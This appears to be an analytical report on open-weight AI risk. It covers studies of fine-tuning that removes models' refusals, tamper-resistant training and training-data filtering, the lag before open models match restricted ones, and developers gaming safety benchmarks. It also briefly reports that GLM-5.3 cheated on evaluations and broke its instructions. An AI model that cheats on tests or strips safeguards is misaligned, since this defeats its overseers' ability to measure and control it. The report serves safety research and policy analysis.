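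The product is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that answers harmless questions well may do worse on dangerous ones. Models can also guess correctly on multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Much of a small model's 55% may therefore come from guessing strategies like this, in which case the gap grows with model size even faster than the product suggests.

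Fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards also worsened its answers to harmless trivia questions. A judging model rated them 10 to 30 percentage points lower, with smaller drops for larger models. Another technique for removing safeguards, which needs no training, left the quality of answers almost unchanged.

### TamperBench and the worst case

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own attacks and measure of success, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues built a common test, *TamperBench*, and first reported results in February 2026. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 variations and kept the one that did the most harm.

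The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Hossain and colleagues count a result only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, the most harmful version of one Qwen model was one whose score on the test had dropped from 59% to 18%. That version agreed to harmful requests, but its answers would have been little use to a criminal.

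Even with the condition, the worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average over the malicious kinds of tampering was nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't have to search long for a method that worked.

Larger models were no harder to strip of their refusals. In preliminary tests with one kind of tampering, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in their respective families. Together, the two projects show that larger models lose their refusals about as easily as smaller ones and have more knowledge to reveal. Neither project covers the largest models of late 2026, but nothing in their results suggests that size alone would protect those models.

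Someone who lacks the skill to remove a model's safeguards can use a model that somebody else has already altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them a house style or the contents of a technical manual. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect is smaller than with malicious training. Hossain and colleagues found the same in newer models. The instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 on their harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85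 after malicious fine-tuning.

Nobody attacks the model in these cases, and the company may not notice the change. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the company might then publish the weakened model or offer it to the public, where people with worse intentions could find it. Repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning could catch the problem, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists this as a possible remedy. But re-testing takes time, and a small firm adapting someone else's model may assume that the original developer has dealt with safety.

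### Training a model to resist

Tamper resistance means that a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to the model. To achieve this, some developers simulate tampering during training and reward the model for staying safe after such changes. Others disrupt the internal activity that harmful requests produce, so that the model can't turn it into a useful answer.

The best-known method of the first kind, TAR, lowered the worst-case score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in TamperBench from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. They also built seven defences into three models themselves, and none resisted the full range of tampering while preserving the model's abilities.

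Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. With careful adjustment, one called Booster reduced the harmfulness score after weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 in a Qwen model, but only to 0.41 in a Llama model. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought the score below 0.82, even after adjustment. These methods may prevent accidental or half-hearted tampering but not a determined attack.

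Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas outside teams need only several hundred steps to break the same kinds of defence. They add that defences which train a model against tampering use a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model trains on it, so later training should have no dangerous knowledge to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

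The full filter has two stages. A keyword search first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats and clears the rest, more than 90% of the text. A small language model then checks the flagged documents to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

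The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but scored no better than chance on one form of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about biological threats for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the missing knowledge back, though it quickly broke one of those earlier defences.

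The same study found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. One existing defence prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to recognise abuse to refuse it.

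O'Brien and colleagues doubted that 10,000 steps of training was enough. They stopped the attack there because they had gone through their dataset twice, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. They were more hopeful that attackers would struggle to find good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts.

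In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would take less than $100 of computing if a suitable dataset were available. They also tested filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of human language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance. This fine-tuning cost less than $80 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

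Recovery did take more computation in larger models, roughly three to six times as much for the largest as for one a little under a quarter of its size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much bigger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, which removes the barrier that O'Brien and colleagues relied on. Where data is scarce, the protection may last only until someone assembles a good dataset and shares it.

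### Whether ignorance guarantees resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned the reasoning behind filtering in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They asked whether a developer could certify a model as resistant just by showing that the dangerous information is gone. Certifying resistance here means proving that any attacker would need at least a certain number of steps. They measured information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing does not help you predict another.

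Their simplest counterexample has one parameter, a. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model answers a × X. Its error is

error = ½(a − 1)²

1. The developer releases the model with a = 0. It answers 0 to everything, so its answers contain no information about the correct ones.
2. At a = 0 the slope of the error is −1, which tells the training process to increase a.
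3. One step of size 1 makes a equal to 1, and the model now gets every answer right.

The model started with no knowledge of the task but learned it in a single step, because its structure already suited the task. Proof that a model lacks certain knowledge on release therefore can't guarantee that it will learn slowly. A filtered language model might also learn the removed material quickly if its training data included enough ordinary biology.

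Rosati and colleagues then retested the Deep Ignorance models. A model's parameters can be changed without changing its answers, and some of the resulting versions learn faster than others in further training. The researchers rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing what either could do at the start. They then trained all four versions for the same 293 steps on WMDP biology questions.

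| Model | Correct on the training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting, which takes few resources and no extra data, eliminated the filtered model's resistance on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model is just as much a problem for the case for filtering, because it looked about as resistant as the filtered one even though its developers had removed nothing. A fair test of resistance therefore has to use the fastest-learning version of a model that an attacker could make with few resources.

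Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported resistance was simply an artefact of how the model's parameters were written, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. A model can memorise the questions it trains on, so the new questions are the better test of recovered knowledge. On those, the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although rewriting had closed a little over half of the original gap. With three runs per version and a spread of several points between runs, the remaining difference could be real or due to chance. Rosati and colleagues are also milder in the paper's discussion section than in its introduction, writing that filtering can still be useful but can't serve as a guarantee.

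O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have replied in print. They had already conceded part of the point in their 2025 paper, writing that other attacks would probably extract more from their models than the ones they had tried.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) strengthens filtering by regularly using some of the removed documents during pre-training to push the model away from the unwanted subject. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone, and the model's general performance hardly suffered. In a model a ninth of that size, the attacker needed only three times as much, so the advantage grew with model size.

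The absolute numbers are small, though. Twenty times as much meant about 2.1 million tokens, compared with the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on. Filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens, far below the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The two studies used different models, subjects and definitions of failure, so neither figure can be taken as the strength of filtering in general. Glarou and Jaggi also measure resistance by the speed of fine-tuning, which Rosati and colleagues found to be very sensitive to rewriting, so their method needs the same retest.

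Casper and colleagues' survey, published in August 2026, came before all three of these papers. It shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance* and is more favorable to filtering than Rosati and colleagues are. But it still concludes that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the job burdensome. The survey leaves open whether they can make it burdensome enough to matter, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

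### What competition changes

Competition affects a model's safeguards before anyone tries to remove them, when a company decides who may train the model further and how much to spend on making the safeguards harder to remove.

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards through further training, and companies disagree about whether to do it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier, and Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as favouring open ones. A company can have good reasons for openness that are unrelated to competition, such as outside research, but a free model can also win users from a competitor that charges.

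Closed models share part of the problem when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service, as most do according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper argues that restricting open weights would therefore not fix the underlying weakness. By contrast, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and can't be reversed, once weights are public. The early prices don't support the claim about cost, since the $0.20 case used a closed model's service. The claim about reversibility is stronger, because a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, test the result and close the account. It can also stop offering the service, but customers who need a specialised model could then go to a rival that still offers it.

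Making a model resist further training brings back the safety tax. A company whose customers compare scores on a knowledge test cannot use a method that cuts its model's score by more than half. Filtering training data takes under 1% of training compute and has little measured effect on general ability, so a developer gives up much less. Adoption loosely fits this difference. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from ten organisations, as of October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. However, some of the six described selecting data for later stages of training, and a company may use a method without reporting it.

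Only one of the ten, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with published tests of what happens after malicious fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records OpenAI's finding that these versions stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability. OpenAI ran these tests in a crowded market, so competition doesn't rule them out. The other nine came without such published tests, even though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as essential to judging the worst an open-weight model could do.

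Casper and colleagues say that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, because the research is risky and any success is partial. Customers add little pressure, since they can't easily tell whether a model's safeguards would survive tampering. Businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes may be an exception, because they have reason to want safeguards that survive their own fine-tuning.

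Filtering training data is harder to undo under commercial pressure than filtering outputs. A developer can loosen an output filter in an afternoon, but restoring missing knowledge to a finished model takes at least some further training and the right data. This protects only the existing model, because the developer has to decide again whether to filter when it trains the next one.

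## How open-weight release shortens the life of access restrictions

A developer can also keep a dangerous model to itself or offer it only to chosen customers. This restriction doesn't rely on refusal training or gaps in the model's knowledge, so further training can't defeat it. It loses its effect when another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can then get the capability without the first developer's permission.

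### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer of a closed model can still limit how heavily someone uses the model, investigate unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model after release. The developer can do none of this to a copy that someone runs privately, because requests to that copy never reach the developer.

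The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can cheaply undo it.

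Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but others have found similar weaknesses in earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the previous version, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

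Publication is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Licences do little to control what people do with their copies. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

A capability stays restricted only while every developer that has it keeps its model weights unpublished. If five developers each had a 20% chance of publishing in a given year, and decided independently, the chance that none would publish that year would be about 33%. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish with minimal evaluation what another considers too dangerous to release.

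### Why companies publish their weights

Giving away an expensive product can make commercial sense. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that the Chinese company Moonshot could use open weights to spread its Kimi K3 model far beyond its own computers and compete with American companies that keep their weights private. Lower prices also attract users. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one software executive says that use of open-weight models has surged because the flagship models are "too expensive", and another says that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

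Many of the claimed benefits of open-weight release go to users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that people can run open-weight models without sending data to a provider and adapt them to particular tasks. The provider can't later change or withdraw a model that someone depends on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

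Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Similarly, *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that only 39 countries have public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer AI chips, so for many governments an open-weight model is the most realistic way to run AI under their own control.

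Some of these benefits don't require publishing the most capable models. Identifying leaf disease on a phone, for example, doesn't take a model that can attack a corporate network. But the commercial reasons for publishing are strongest for the most capable models, since those can take customers from a closed rival.

### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. It gives a rough estimate of how long a restriction can last:

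life of a restriction ≈ open-weight lag − delay before the restriction starts

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, a company that restricts a model from its first day keeps the capability scarce for about six months. A government that takes two months to impose the same restriction keeps it scarce for about four. The relevant lag is the one for the particular capability, which can differ from the lag in general ability.

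In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. He scored models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over several years. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

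| On 3 December 2026 | Score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best Chinese open-weight model) | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag at release measures a restriction's life better than the lag on 3 December, because it counts the days when only closed models had the capability. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was about two months. The lag on 3 December, about three months for the Chinese model and six for the American one, shows how far behind the open-weight developers are now, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

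The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single score. According to Epoch AI, most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses this score to compare the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the best closed models from six to seven months before October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

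Like Raschka's December figures, this estimate measures the lag from the date of the comparison. GLM-5.3's weights had been public since late August, so the model was only about five or six months behind GPT-5.4 when people could first download it.

AISI ran its own tests and estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and the simulations lack active defenders. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

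Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of around three months in an October 2025 estimate and four months for the period since January 2026. The general lag therefore doesn't appear to be shrinking, although AISI found that the lag in cyber ability was.

### How long the Mythos Preview restriction lasted

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but did not release it commercially, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

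Adding an estimated lag in cyber capabilities to 7 April gives a date by which an open-weight equivalent should have appeared. In another estimate, reported by Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

| Estimate of the cyber lag | Length | Implied date of an open equivalent |
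|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Amodei, May 2026 | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| AISI, open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

Lee and Barry used GLM-5.3 to calculate their estimate after the model had come out, so the estimate isn't a prediction. AISI warned that its own figures were not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

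Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights on 28 August, 143 days (just under five months) after Anthropic's announcement. This was at the early end of AISI's newer range and much earlier than the older range and Amodei's estimate imply.

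Whether GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent depends on the test. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces Z.ai's own results, in which the model scores 84.5 at finding known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8. On one test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4, but remained behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's cyber score is 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with similar capabilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has some interest in saying so, since it competes with Z.ai and argues that such models are dangerous.

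The restriction lasted 143 days if a close substitute is enough to end its protection. If only an equal score counts, it had not failed when Lee and Barry published on 16 October, so it is a censored case with a lifetime of at least 192 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have closed the gap when its weights came out on 4 November, but its high general score doesn't establish how well it hacks.

Other closed models had made the capabilities Anthropic restricted less exclusive long before August. GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, scored 162 on Epoch AI's measure. By late June, OpenAI had made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and it was outperforming Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI could still monitor its users or cut them off, but Z.ai gave up that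 power over anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3.

### The June restriction and Kimi K3

The US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Axios reported that on 23 June the administration was still debating the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such a restriction can cover an American company's service but not the weights that a Chinese company publishes.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and promised to release its weights at the end of the month. In Moonshot's own tests, the model generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Fable 5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it better at building exploits than GLM-5.2, which had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model in June. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights became public.

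Kimi K3 therefore gave foreign users a strong alternative to Fable 5, but not an equal one. By Raschka's count, Fable 5 set its score 177 days before 3 December, on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeded that score when its weights came out on 4 November, about 148 days later. So even if the US government had kept Fable 5 from foreigners since its first day, it could have kept that level of general ability from them for five months at most. This sequence doesn't show that the restriction led Moonshot to publish the weights, since the company had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

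A ban on open weights would have been a more direct response. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, says the US government debated one over the summer and decided against it. A ban would have applied to Amazon, whose model was six months behind, but not to Moonshot, whose model was three months behind.

### What benchmark parity leaves out

Two models with the same score can differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Developers can prepare, deliberately or not, for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. If the same difference applied to hacking, an open model that truly matched Mythos Preview would arrive months later than public scores suggest.

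A score also doesn't show how the model got it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A model that cheats to find an answer on a test may not be able to solve the same problem in a real attack. Open-weight models also seem less dependable at ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart write that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

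Hardware is another obstacle. KIberblick puts GLM-5.3's minimum requirement at 217 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few people own a computer that can run either model, though they can rent one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI within a year, so a capability may reach ordinary computers several months after it reaches organisations with large machines.

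All of this suggests that benchmark scores make restrictions look shorter-lived than they are. But differences in safeguards and price suggest that restrictions may lose their effect sooner than the scores imply. A criminal may get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a higher-scoring closed model if GLM-5.3 answers and the closed model doesn't. AISI paid about $85 to run one of its long simulated attacks with either of two Claude models. It estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper models, and wouldn't lose an account when an attempt was noticed.

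### Whether restricting weights misses the main risk

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on open weights aim at the wrong target. It says that closed models share the weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning, and that people who can't get a model openly may get one somewhere unsupervised, such as through an unapproved tool, computers rented abroad or a provider outside Western regulation. The paper cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. It recommends putting controls in the chips themselves, so that a government could verify how people run powerful models without restricting who may download them.

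*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counters that a closed model's developer can still cut off an attacker's access. It proposes restricting only the most capable models and leaving small ones open, so the farmers and governments mentioned earlier could keep most of their current access.

The evidence for displacement is too weak to support the argument. Office workers who use a forbidden chatbot want help with their work, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether a criminal could find an unrestricted model that builds exploits. The smuggling case also counts against the paper's own proposal, because chip smugglers can look for chips without the new controls. But the paper is right that one country can't keep a capability scarce by itself. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both came from outside the United States, and a restriction that covers only American developers lasts no longer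 than it takes the fastest foreign developer to catch up.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Baptista and Chen reported, and argued that small security teams and free software developers need advanced tools too. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. The disagreement is about whether defenders with early access can do enough before attackers get the same tools.

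### What a delay of months is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Organisations in Project Glasswing used this time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for 12 June describes a dramatic rise in public reports of serious flaws around late March, when Glasswing partners got the model. The timing suggests the model contributed, though other tools were also improving. Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the model.

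Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have installed the correction. A delay prevents attacks with the newly available model only if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start

If finding a flaw takes 30 days, fixing it takes 60 and installing the fix takes 40, a head start of 143 days leaves 13 days before the open-weight model arrives. If users take 60 days to install the fix, the model arrives 7 days before they finish.

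The last step, getting a published fix to users, can be especially dangerous because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) looked at Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, which would make the same head start more useful.

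Defenders get another head start each time a closed developer gives them a better model first. By October, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber measure, 11 points above GLM-5.3. But the organisations that Anthropic chose got most of the benefit from the first head start. A small team outside Project Glasswing could install others' fixes, but it couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own software. For software that only such teams maintain, those 143 days may have passed with nobody looking for the flaws.

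## How safety tests lose their meaning

Developers rely largely on test results to decide whether to restrict a model and how heavily to filter it. If the results stop meaning what people think they mean, those decisions go wrong, even though nobody has changed a filter or a policy.

Safety is hard to measure directly, so tests use a proxy, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The score is informative as long as developers raise it mainly by making their models safer. Once customers, investors or regulators reward a high score, developers benefit from anything that raises it, even if it doesn't make their models safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

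Suppose two developers each have ten weeks before a release. A week of safety research adds one point to a model's real safety and one point to its score. A week of preparing for the test adds three points to the score and nothing to safety. A developer that spends all ten weeks on research raises its score by 10 points. A rival that spends five weeks on each raises its score by 20 points but improves real safety only half as much. Neither has lied, but a customer who picks the model with the higher score gets the less safe one.

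### Training on test-like data

The clearest measurements come from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores and ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request and picks the better of the answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" fine-tuned models on a fixed budget, varying the share of Arena data, to measure how much a developer could gain from training on visitors' requests. It evaluated the models on ArenaHard, a separate test whose results closely track the Arena's rankings. With no Arena data, a model won 23.5% of its comparisons. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

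Arena visitors write new requests every day, so a model can't do well just by memorising old ones. One that does well has presumably learned what visitors tend to ask and which answers they like. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data a model could learn this from, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Singh and colleagues don't show that either company trained on its share. A company could have a good reason to do so, since real requests also help it build a more useful product.

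Developers can game a safety test with public questions the same way they can game the Arena, though the Arena measures popularity rather than safety. A developer could train a model to refuse requests worded like those in the test without making it refuse the same requests in other words.

### Reporting the best of many

The Arena also let some developers enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard. They found no private versions from academic labs.

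To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the 17-point difference is ordinary chance, and a developer that can withdraw the lower score benefits from it. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, chance variation in one entry's score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of two identical entries would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points.

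Real candidates for release differ from one another, so choosing the best one can raise a score more than choosing among identical copies. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may be real, because Arena visitors may prefer one version. Several of the researchers, including Singh, work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and built the models in these experiments. They disclosed this, and anyone allowed to make two entries could repeat the test with identical copies.

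The worst result of a safety test is usually the one worth reporting, because an attacker can search for it. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, therefore keeps the most harmful of 40 variations. A developer that ran 40 variations of a safety test could instead publish the most flattering result without reporting any false numbers.

### One exam, three scores

A developer can also improve a result by changing what counts as success. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers scored the same answers in several ways.

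| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants | 80.5% to 92.4% (average 85.8%) |

The choice of measure matters far more for weaker models. The gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least consistent.

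Each scoring rule suits a different use. A programmer who can check the answers may need only one success in several tries, but a safeguard has to work every time. A model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time looks safe on a single try. If its failures are independent, someone who makes the request 100 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer.

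The exam contains no safety questions. Its scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from tasks that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a service that handles only text might be much more consistent.

### Choosing a test that rewards general ability

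If a safety test mostly measures how capable a model is, its scores will rise with every new generation of models, whether or not anyone works on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many of the safety tests then in use had this problem. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.
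2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the single weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%).
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

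| Safety test | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering as people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answering as people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
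| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A developer that reported only TruthfulQA and ETHICS could therefore show steady progress on safety by training bigger models, even if those models also became more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Competition makes this choice tempting because developers already pay for capability, which also raises these scores, while fixing a problem that gets worse with capability takes extra work.

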